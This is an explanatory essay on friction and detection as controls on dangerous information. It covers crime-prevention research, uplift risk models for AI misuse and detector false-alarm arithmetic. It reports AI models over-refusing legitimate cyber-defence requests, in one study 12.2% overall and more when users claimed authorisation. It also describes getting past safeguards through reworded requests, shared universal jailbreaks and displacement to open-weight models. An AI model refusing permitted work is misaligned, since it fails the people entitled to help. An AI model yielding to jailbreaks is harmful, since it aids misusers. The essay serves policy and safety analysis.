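# Friction and Detection as Controls on Access to Dangerous Information

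## What does it mean to control dangerous information by friction or detection?

Knowledge that helps people do both valuable work and serious harm is usually called *dual-use*. Biology has many examples. A laboratory that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples come from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

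Controlling dangerous information by friction or detection means leaving it available but making misuse slower, costlier or easier to notice. *Friction* is the extra time, money, skill or paperwork that a rule adds to an act without making the act impossible. *Detection* means noticing misuse, or preparation for it, so that someone can stop, ban or punish the person responsible. Both are milder than *prevention*, a rule by which those who control the information, such as governments, journals or companies, aim to deny access to everyone, or to a whole class of people, whatever their purpose.

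### The defender and the criminal

Someone who asks an AI model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws may own the code and want to fix the flaws, or may have stolen it and want to use them to break in. Both could word the request identically. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) uses this example to show why AI developers struggle to decide what their models should refuse.

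A stated purpose is little help, because a criminal can lie about it or leave it out. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening lines. Both asked for the same actions, which amounted to collecting passwords from cloud storage and deleting the logs that would record it. All three models refused one version and carried out the other.

The technical content of a request shows how much the model would contribute to an attack. A plain scan for flaws contributes little. If the user also wants a working *exploit*, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, the model would be doing the main technical work. If the user wants it to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model would be doing nearly all of the work. Linder and colleagues recommend judging requests this way. Their method separates the extreme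 cases, but it does not show whether a plain scan is legitimate or harmful. Anthropic described the same difficulty with penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems, when it explained its rules for cybersecurity requests in July 2026. The legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that honest users tended to get less help when they told a model they were authorised. The study examined 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them or gave evasive, generic answers. The rate was 21.8% when students mentioned being authorised defenders and 11.6% when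 they did not. Some of that gap could arise because people probably explain themselves more when a request looks bad, but removing the mention of authorisation while keeping the task the same lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often pose as security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious. The models date from 2024 and the exact rates have probably changed since, but a model still can't verify who a user is from a typed claim alone.

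### What each kind of rule changes

A small piece of arithmetic separates the three terms. Say that a person stands to gain G from some misuse, that carrying it out costs C, and that there is a probability p that someone catches the person and imposes a penalty L. A person who calculates goes ahead when

G > C + p × L.

Friction raises C. Detection raises p. Prevention tries to take the option away, so that the person has no sum to do.

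Real people seldom calculate so neatly, and the formula leaves out that detection can also stop an act before the person benefits from it. Still, the formula shows that friction and detection burden different people. Everyone who performs the act bears C, including the defender who only wants to fix the code, while p × L falls only on misusers, as long as the detector makes no mistakes. The formula also shows why detection alone is not enough, because if L is zero, raising p has no effect. A provider of AI models therefore needs a way to respond to what its monitoring finds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists several responses to suspected violations, ranging from a warning or slower service to the loss of the account.

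Criminologists have long made the same distinction. The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* describes a scheme, published by Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke in 2003, of 25 techniques for making crime less attractive in particular places. One group of techniques increases the effort of a crime and another increases the risk. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists steering locks and anti-robbery screens under effort, and neighbourhood watch under risk. A steering lock makes a car slower to steal even when nobody is watching, while a watching neighbour does not make the theft any more work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI, aiming to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for people who should not have it.

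### Why real rules mix them

Most actual rules do more than one of these things. The clearest example is the *identity check*, in which a provider verifies who a user or customer is. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes such checks for AI models. Users who ask about sensitive topics, such as viral surface proteins, would first have to verify their identity or credentials, with stronger proof required for more dangerous topics. For topics of moderate risk, an ordinary identity service would be enough, at a one-off cost that Wybitul puts below $2 per user. This adds a little friction, but Wybitul expects most of the benefit to come from the record the check creates, which lets investigators trace misuse afterwards and may deter some people from trying. For the riskiest topics, users would need a professional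 certificate, such as a government licence to handle dangerous pathogens. For anyone who cannot pass it, this check amounts to prevention, and it would also shut out some honest users, such as a competent virologist in a country that issues no such certificate.

Wybitul proposes a design but has not tested it on users. Wybitul estimates that even if a provider required verification for every question about pathogens, only about 0.85% of queries would be affected. That figure is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the share would be far higher for a working microbiologist.

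Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which is already in operation, shows the same mixture. It lets security professionals apply for models that block less of their work. This is a form of *tiered access*, which means giving more of a capability to users who prove more about themselves and accept more oversight. Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and wait up to about a week for an answer. The company normally retains data on what approved users do so that it can look for misuse. It rejects some applicants outright, such as organisations whose main business is not defence against attacks.

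### Levels of friction

Since most rules fall somewhere between free access and an effective ban, it helps to have a scale for the space in between. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), supplies one, running from acts that happen by default to acts that nobody can perform:

0. The act is automatic, required or heavily subsidised.
1. It is legal, common and advertised, with hardly any obstacles.
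2. It is available and mostly safe, but annoying to get.
3. It is illegal or tricky, and may bring legal trouble or a serious loss of status.
4. It is illegal, and the authorities will try to stop or ruin anyone who does it, as with murder.
5. Governments will go to almost any length to stop it, as with terrorism and nuclear weapons.
6. It is physically impossible, like perpetual motion.

Mowshowitz argues that how easy an act is and what happens to people who try it matter more in practice than whether it is legal. Permits and delays can make building a house as hard as committing a crime, even though building is legal. If nobody enforces a ban, the banned act may stay at level 2, no harder than something legal but tiresome.

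The main example is sports betting in the United States, which moved from level 2 to level 1. Betting was already available to people who looked for it, but participation rose sharply once it arrived on their phones and in the broadcasts they were watching. Mowshowitz would return it to level 2 rather than ban it, with betting at physical venues and no great effort to chase people who get round the rules online. The example is imperfect evidence about friction alone, because easy apps and heavy advertising arrived together and either could have drawn people in. The scale also combines the two, since level 1 includes being advertised. The example does support the narrower claim about law: participation changed enormously between two levels that both left betting within reach.

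The scale also places friction, detection and prevention on one continuum. Level 2 is friction almost by definition. From level 3 upwards, more and more of the deterrent comes from the chance of getting caught and the consequences. Only level 6 removes the option, and no legislature can put anything at that level. A rule that aims at prevention usually reaches level 4 or 5, where it creates a great deal of both friction and detection. How close it comes to prevention depends on the subject and the enforcement.

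Mowshowitz's essay also advises considering relative friction, because people drift towards whichever option is easiest. Making one source of dangerous information harder to use may therefore cause *displacement*, in which would-be misusers move to another method, source or place. The essay also warns that AI is reducing frictions that depended on tedium. Employers could once assume that a job applicant had taken some trouble to apply, but by Mowshowitz's account, AI-written applications have ended that in the software industry. AI could similarly weaken a rule that protects dangerous knowledge only by making it laborious to assemble.

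### Where a rule can act

To do harm with information, a person has to obtain it, use it and, often, acquire physical materials as well. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) traces misuse through similar steps and considers where to intervene. Its examples suggest four points where a rule can act.

| Point of control | What the rule governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whether the information comes out at all | Researchers decide not to publish a discovery that could cause severe harm if it spread |
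| Access | Who can get it | A provider checks new customers against a list of known scammers |
| Use | What people do with it | A filter blocks certain kinds of output from an AI model |
| Physical materials | Whether anyone can turn it into a weapon | Governments restrict exports of the ingredients of chemical weapons |

Control over publication is the least selective kind because it withholds a finding from every reader. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about withholding insights into how to build AI, and they worry more broadly that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Controls applied at a later stage can be more selective because there is then a customer to check or a pattern of behaviour to examine.

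Physical materials matter because information alone seldom hurts anyone. A design for a new toxin is dangerous only if somebody can make and spread the toxin, so much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals rather than knowledge. A *chokepoint* is a step on the way to harm that is hard to avoid and that someone can watch or control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen each order for dangerous genetic sequences before producing it.

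### Hosted and open-weight models

For AI models, where a rule can apply depends on who holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and used to turn an input into an output. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, where users send their requests, so the provider can see, limit and end their use. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall them after their release.

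*Safeguards* are measures that stop or discourage misuse of a model. They include training the model to refuse some requests, banning accounts, and running a *classifier*, a program that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. Some safeguards are separate from the model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable is open to the general public.

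A classifier can block harmless questions or let dangerous ones through, and its designers choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. The system sent blocked questions to a weaker model, so a student asking about cell division might get a poorer answer. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported that it diverted about 85% fewer questions in tests. The classifier still blocked dual-use questions in fields such as virology and toxicology, where it could not tell a drug developer from someone planning an attack.

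Safeguards against misuse can also obstruct defenders, as they did after an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first tried to use hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," the chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026). His company depends on open models, which may help explain his enthusiasm, and the disclosure adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Still, the staff switched to another source when the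 first became harder to use, which is the same displacement expected of misusers.

That possibility is why arguments about AI models so often focus on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic applies a version of this idea to software flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but is readier to let the model find the rest, reasoning that attackers can find those anyway and defenders gain from hearing about them first. However, each new release changes what people can already do, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large amount.

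## How can friction reduce misuse if determined people still get through?

Friction reduces misuse by making some people give up before they succeed. If the extra work leads half of the people who would have caused harm to quit, the harm halves, provided that those who continue are no more destructive than those who quit. An obstacle's effect therefore depends on how long people will keep trying.

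Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a model around that quantity in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs sets out what an imaginary company would have to show before releasing, behind safeguards, an AI model that could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the work. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the motive was that developers could measure how well safeguards resist attack but had no good way to use the result to decide whether to release a model.

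### The uplift model

*Uplift* here means an AI model's marginal risk. Clymer and colleagues estimate it for novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Their estimate excludes states and well-funded groups.

A *time-cost curve* gives a novice's chance of success after a certain amount of work. A *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how long novices will work before they stop, with time taking the place of money. Together they give the yearly risk:

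R = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, S(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people stop at time t. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

The company works out R for three situations and then takes a difference:

1. **No AI model.** Experts judge how hard the harmful project already is and how many people would see it through. This existing risk is seldom zero.
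2. **The AI model without safeguards.** Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities show how much faster a novice could progress with its help. S(t) now climbs sooner.
3. **The AI model with safeguards.** The novice has to spend time getting round them, so S(t) shifts to the right.
4. **Uplift.** The company subtracts the risk in the first situation from the risk in the third.

The shift in the third step has an exact form. Suppose a novice needs r answers from the AI model and can put Q of them to use per week, which makes r/Q weeks of work. Getting those answers past the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks, a figure the company obtains by paying testers to break in. The chance of success that an unhindered novice has after r/Q weeks then comes only after r/Q + E(r) weeks:

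S_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = S_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

(The paper's printed formula for the situation with no AI model uses the curve for an unsafeguarded one, evidently a slip, since its definitions supply a separate curve.)

Safeguards can reduce the uplift from an AI model to about zero, but they can't remove the risk that existed before it, because someone who finds the model too troublesome to use can still work without it.

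### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. A novice needs 100 answers from an AI model and can use five a week, so the project takes 20 weeks. Safeguards add one working day per answer, or 20 weeks in all, which brings the total to 40. Without any AI model, the project would take 80 weeks. For simplicity, everyone who lasts long enough succeeds and everyone who stops early fails. The risk then depends only on the share of people for whom W, the time they are willing to spend, exceeds the time needed.

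Suppose first that W follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks. Roughly a tenth of those still working then give up each week, however long they have already worked. The share who last beyond t weeks is e^(−t/10), which is 13.5% at 20 weeks and 1.8% at 40. Doubling the time the task takes from 20 weeks to 40 therefore prevents about 86% of the successes.

Now suppose W has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a small group will persist for a very long time. Let P(W > t) = 2/t for any t above two weeks. The share who persist falls from 10% at 20 weeks to 5% at 40, so the same safeguards prevent only half of the successes.

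| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist, exponential | Share who persist, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model without safeguards | 20 | 13.5% | 10% |
| AI model with safeguards | 40 | 1.8% | 5% |
| No AI model | 80 | 0.03% | 2.5% |

The gap between the two cases widens as the company adds friction. To cut successes to a tenth of their original number, it would need to add 23 weeks in the exponential case and 180 weeks in the heavy-tailed one. In the heavy-tailed case, each added week makes a smaller share of the remaining people quit, because the less persistent tend to quit first.

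It would be hard to tell from ordinary evidence which case is real. The typical person in the heavy-tailed group gives up sooner, after four weeks rather than seven, and at ten weeks only 20% of that group are still working, compared with 37% of the other. A survey of typical would-be offenders could easily lead a company to overestimate how well its safeguards deter people. The few people who persist longest are the ones who matter, and hardly anyone has observed them. Clymer and colleagues propose filling this gap with expert judgement, and they describe the result as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

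They also list six assumptions and admit that some are false. One is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long the work takes, which leaves out money and fear. Another is that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. A sensible novice would skip any question that takes more time to get past the safeguards than its answer saves, so the real delay could be shorter than predicted.

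The model also fixes the number of attempts per year. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong forum post about similar risk models, objected to this kind of assumption because attacks may multiply once they become very profitable, and defenders may improve once their losses mount. A fixed number also leaves out people who never try because they hear that an AI model is well guarded. These errors bias the result in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The risk model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for producing a reliable number.

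### Small obstacles and casual users

The blogger Scott Alexander gave an early statement of this idea in 2009, in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*. While visiting China, Alexander got around the state's internet filter by using a free proxy, a server that fetches blocked pages on the user's behalf. Many Chinese people could do the same after a few minutes' reading. Alexander argued that the filter still works because few people will look up how to set up a proxy unless they already distrust the government and want a particular foreign site.

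The essay's other examples are more everyday. Shops offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television, knowing that many buyers will never fill in the form. A group blog invited readers to email posts to a moderator and received very few, while a successor site that made posting easier soon had plenty. Alexander offers these as observations and admits he has no unifying theory to explain them. Later field research on censorship is better evidence for the claim about China.

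All of these people were only mildly motivated. They would fall near zero on the uplift model's willingness distribution, where ten minutes of paperwork is enough to stop someone. Clymer and colleagues exclude such people by counting only attempts that last more than two weeks. Trivial inconveniences are therefore most relevant to quick, impulsive misuse, and they are poor evidence of how friction affects someone who has already worked on a project for three months.

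### What happens to the people who are put off

Criminologists have studied stronger motives. *Situational crime prevention*, the approach behind Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's list of 25 techniques, changes the settings in which crimes happen rather than the people who commit them. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) traces the approach to British Home Office research in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers there found that whether a youth ran away from a probation hostel or training school depended more on how staff ran the place than on the youth's personality or background.

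Clarke and Cornish later developed the rational choice perspective, in which offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, but often hastily and with poor information. Most of the techniques for preventing crime deal with physical things such as locks and lighting. But the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's list includes one that restricts information, "censor details of modus operandi", under the heading of discouraging imitation.

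The standard objection was that offenders would go elsewhere, and sometimes they did. Clarke reports that when New York's buses began to require exact fares, bus robberies fell but subway robberies rose. In Britain, steering locks protected new cars, but thieves stole more of the older cars without them.

Such displacement turned out to be less common than critics expected. Clarke cites a 1994 review by René Hesseling of 55 studies, 22 of which found no displacement. In the rest, displacement never cancelled out the whole benefit. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that crime was more likely to fall in the streets around a policed area than to move into them. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found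 displacement uncommon.

The best example in Clarke's book is a helmet law that reduced theft unintentionally. Between 1980 and 1986, West Germany progressively enforced a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000, because a thief who acted on impulse seldom had a helmet and would attract attention by riding without one. Thieves who only needed a ride home could have taken cars or bicycles instead, but car thefts rose by only a few thousand, and bicycle thefts ended the period lower than they began. The law combined friction with detection, since a thief had to bring a helmet or risk being stopped. Helmet laws had little effect on theft in the United States, where states introduced them piecemeal.

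Displacement to other methods can be rare even when people are desperate. Britain replaced its toxic household gas with non-toxic gas in the 1960s and 1970s, and the national suicide rate fell by about 40%. Clarke argues that many suicidal crises pass, so a person who cannot act at once may never act.

*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing by the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN), explains why so many offenders stop. Much crime depends on an easy opportunity. A burglar who knows one neighbourhood would have to learn the escape routes and risks of another, and many don't think it's worth the trouble.

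This evidence can miss displaced crime because researchers mostly look for it in neighbouring streets, where a burglar who has switched to fraud in another city won't show up. Clarke quotes the criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease, who pointed out that displaced crime spread thinly over many places and types of offence can't be distinguished from ordinary statistical variation.

The findings may also apply poorly to AI models. Burglars stay put partly because moving takes effort, but someone refused by one AI provider can open another's website in seconds. Hugging Face staff switched models when hosted ones refused to analyse an attack. Friction on one AI model probably displaces misuse more than a lock on one front door displaces burglary, unless the alternatives are noticeably worse or equally well guarded.

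### The most dangerous people may be the hardest to deter

Burglars and joyriders are also not the people governments and AI companies worry about most. EUCPN accepts that organised groups have the money, knowledge and international contacts to get round obstacles, and it expects human traffickers to move to another region or country rather than stop. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reviews cases in which such measures had side effects, and mentions a study in which pirates changed tactics after ships and ports improved their protection.

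Aircraft hijacking is the most closely studied case of determined offenders meeting a new obstacle. *Testing a rational choice model* found that new hijacking attempts became less likely after airports brought in metal detectors and law enforcement officers at passenger checkpoints. But *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which analysed attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. A University of Alabama article about Enders's work, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, says that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

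CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises research, reports a similar result from a meta-analysis of five studies, in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades that Enders and Sandler covered, so the confirmation is less independent than it appears.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, argue that whether terrorists substitute one attack for another depends on the features of the attack. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for using situational methods against terrorists, but they too wanted more research on displacement. The hijacking record is still a serious warning, because a group that can serve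 its cause through several kinds of attack has less reason to abandon violence when one kind becomes difficult.

The uplift model can overstate how much friction reduces damage because it uses a single figure, D, for the damage from every success. If two people who will never give up join the 100 in the exponential case, raising the time needed from 20 weeks to 40 cuts expected successes from 15.5 to 3.8, a fall of 75%. But if each of those two would do 20 times as much damage as anyone else, expected damage falls by only 22%, because most of it comes from the two people whom friction doesn't stop.

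Defenders of friction can reply that the novices in the model need the AI's help because they lack skill, and without skill even a determined person may fail. Determined people also respond somewhat to difficulty. Clarke points out that bank and post office robberies fell substantially when staff got better physical protection, although hardened criminals commit many of them. Friction can also give the police more time to notice a project, twice as long if it takes 40 weeks instead of 20, and this could matter more than the number of people who quit.

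How strong these replies are depends on the harm. A bank that loses half as much money to fraud is clearly better off, even if the most skilled thieves continue. But a single successful attack with an engineered pandemic could outweigh all the attempts that failed, so friction that stops only less committed people leaves much of the danger in place.

### One success can spread

In the model, each novice also has to do all the work of getting past the safeguards. In practice, people share what they find. A *jailbreak* is a trick, often a special wording, that gets an AI model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works on almost any question and takes no skill to apply. Once somebody posts one online, E(r) falls to nearly zero for everyone who reads the post. The person who posts it may not want to harm anyone, since many people break safeguards for fun or prestige.

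When people share the jailbreaks they find, the time the first person takes matters more than the average time. An obstacle that would delay one person for a long time may therefore delay a large group only briefly. Suppose one person takes 100 weeks on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the time is exponentially distributed. If 100 people search independently, the first will succeed after one week on average.

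Clymer and colleagues simulate this with novices who begin projects at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes time to rise because people still have to do the rest of the work. In the worked example above, a person who had spent 20 of the 40 weeks when the jailbreak appeared would have made as much progress as an unhindered person makes in 10, and would need another 10 weeks to finish. With the settings that Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk takes three months to pass the company's limit. They give the company one month to repair the safeguards or, if it can't, to restrict access to the AI model.

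The imaginary company also tries to limit how long each jailbreak works. It pays people who report jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the ones it has discovered. A shared jailbreak then lets its users avoid friction only until the company has dealt with it.

This reply applies only to slow projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and they leave harms that need only a few days or a few requests as an open problem. They also assume in their simulation that a public jailbreak attracts no additional attempts, which seems optimistic for one that makes the news. Repairing its safeguards doesn't let a company recall what the AI model has already produced. If someone shares finished attack code, others can use it without the jailbreak or the AI model.

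### AI can remove older friction

AI models can reduce the need for years of training, as well as the tedium that Mowshowitz had in mind. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could handle cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. The best models in 2025 began to complete tasks that normally require ten or more years of experience.

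A model's test scores don't show how much a beginner gains from it, so *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang for an unskilled hacker, measured the gain directly. It divided harmful computer tasks into steps and had 38 novices make 101 attempts at them. Novices with code from AI models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). This fits the concern that AI models help beginners do harm, but the interval is wide, and getting a step further is not the same as finishing the task.

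*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) reached a broader conclusion, that AI would make several kinds of attack more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. This is a forecast rather than an observation, based on estimates that human experts, and AI models playing the part of experts, made from test scores. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned from the US research organisation RAND, started from the premise that researchers still know little about how the added risk is spread among attackers of different skill.

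Friction is still useful because safeguards can restore some of the delay that an AI model removes. In the worked example, the AI model cut the project from 80 weeks to 20, and safeguards raised it to 40. That was half the time the project took before AI, but twice the time it would have taken with an unguarded model.

But a company can restore friction only on its own AI model, and the baseline shifts as other models improve. Suppose unguarded rival models cut the time needed without the company's model from 80 weeks to 40. The time needed with its safeguarded model is also 40 weeks, so using it now adds no risk as the risk model defines it. In the heavy-tailed case, however, the share of people who would succeed without the company's model has doubled from 2.5% to 5%.

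## When does detection deter or stop misuse, and when does it come too late?

Detection can work on people whom friction doesn't stop, because the police can still catch someone who will never give up. It can deter people who expect the authorities to find out, interrupt an attempt if someone notices in time, or identify the culprit afterwards. Identifying the culprit comes too late to help the first victims but may prevent a second attack.

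Detection deters misuse only if people believe beforehand that they might be caught, so a secret detector deters nobody. Detection can also interrupt misuse if it is fast enough, whether or not it is secret. Identifying the person responsible can still succeed months later if the records survive.

### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

The sum introduced earlier, G > C + p × L, treats the chance of a penalty and its size as interchangeable. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 both come to $1,000. The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1968 when people would treat such prospects as equal. In his model, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted, a person compares the value of an honest use of time with the expected value of an offence:

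EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

In this formula, p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the person values each outcome. Someone indifferent to risk values the two prospects above equally. Someone who enjoys risk prefers the 1% chance, so raising p deters that person more than raising f by the same percentage. Judges already tended to believe that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. Becker pointed out that, within the model, this belief implies that offenders enjoy risk.

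The model also explains the appeal of harsh penalties that courts seldom impose. Convicting more offenders requires more spending on police, judges and juries. If offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save that money by letting the probability of conviction, p, fall towards zero and raising the punishment, f, to compensate. Becker thought this helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them severely.

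The evidence gives little support to that bargain. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin found most convincing, three found no deterrent effect from tougher punishment. One of them looked at young men reaching the age at which they would be tried as adults. They put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching that age, but the study found no convincing change in the offending they reported. California's "three strikes" law did better, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

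Results for policing are more consistent. One randomised experiment roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls reporting crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin suggests that arrest alone harms a person, however light the sentence, because it can bring the disapproval of family and friends and the loss of a job.

Detection still needs some consequence to deter misuse. In the fifth study, a randomised trial, people with unpaid fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent and nearly certain jail term, even a short one. An AI company that bans an account imposes a much smaller penalty. Other people may never learn of the ban, and the user may be able to open another account the same day.

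Deterrence by police patrols doesn't carry over neatly to people at computers. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud changed much less, presumably because fraudsters had never worried much about patrols. Nagin distinguishes between police acting as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime before it starts, and as "apprehension agents", who pursue people afterwards, and credits the sentinels with most of the deterrence. An AI provider that visibly blocks a request on the spot acts more like a sentinel, while one that reads its logs and bans people days later acts as an apprehension agent, a role for which the evidence of deterrence is thin.

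Deterrence fails with people who are sure they won't be caught and with people who don't care if they are. The threat of prison won't deter an attacker who plans to die, and a hacker working for a foreign government may be beyond the reach of any court that would convict. These groups include some of the people governments worry about most, and detection helps against them only if someone can use it to interrupt what they are doing.

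### The timing condition

Detection can interrupt an attempt only if

time to notice + time to respond < time to harm,

with all three measured from the first act that a detector could have seen. The same detector can be ample for one kind of misuse and useless for another.

A biological weapons project is usually slow, which leaves plenty of time to detect it and respond. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 to 1993, before killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how members sprayed what they hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood in 1993. Neighbours complained about the stench and the jelly-like substance falling around them. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack, about two years later.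 The anthrax turned out to be a vaccine strain that seems to have harmed no one, but a prompt test might have exposed the cult before the subway attack.

An earlier police action did more good by accident. In 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It kept its aim, but did not take up biological weapons again until 1992, more than a year later. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the conclusion of a study based on interviews with imprisoned members, which found that police pressure can "substantially inhibit" such programmes even when it is "not an effective deterrent".

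Cyberattacks leave defenders far less time to respond. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to other machines on it. For criminal groups in 2025, this averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which the attackers began to copy data out within four minutes. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the breaches that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed.

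The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the two companies studied different incidents and firms tend to call in investigators when their own defences have failed. Even so, the difference between two weeks and half an hour is large. Only an automatic response, such as cutting a machine off from the network, can be quick enough to stop the fastest criminals.

Spies stay longer, with a median of 122 days in the same data. Late detection is more useful against them, because a spy who has read a company's email for four months would otherwise keep reading it. When harm builds up gradually, detection that misses the deadline still prevents some of it.

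A single download leaves almost no time to intervene. Once someone has copied a file containing, say, the design of a toxin, they can pass it on. A server log may still help identify who took it. If using the file requires months of laboratory work, the police may also be able to interrupt that work, but they would have to notice it by some other sign, such as an order for materials.

### Most alarms are false

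Fast detection doesn't help if the real alarm is buried among thousands of false ones, which happens when misuse is rare. Suppose an AI provider has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning something terrible. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones.

| Stage | Honest users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
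|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | about 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| After a review that clears 99% of false alarms | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |

A flagged user is therefore almost certainly innocent. The *base-rate fallacy* is trusting an alarm too much because you neglect how rare the guilty are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that because of this fallacy, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a system for detecting hackers. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would find, on average, 0.1 more guilty users, while cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would spare 9,000 honest ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest user in a million.

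A second review makes the problem manageable, but at 15 minutes for each of the 10,000 alarms, it would take one person 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of work. The reviewer also needs information that the detector lacked, or they will repeat its mistakes. The table's figures hold only if the reviewer never clears a malicious user, which is optimistic when the reviewer expects 999 out of 1,000 alarms to be false.

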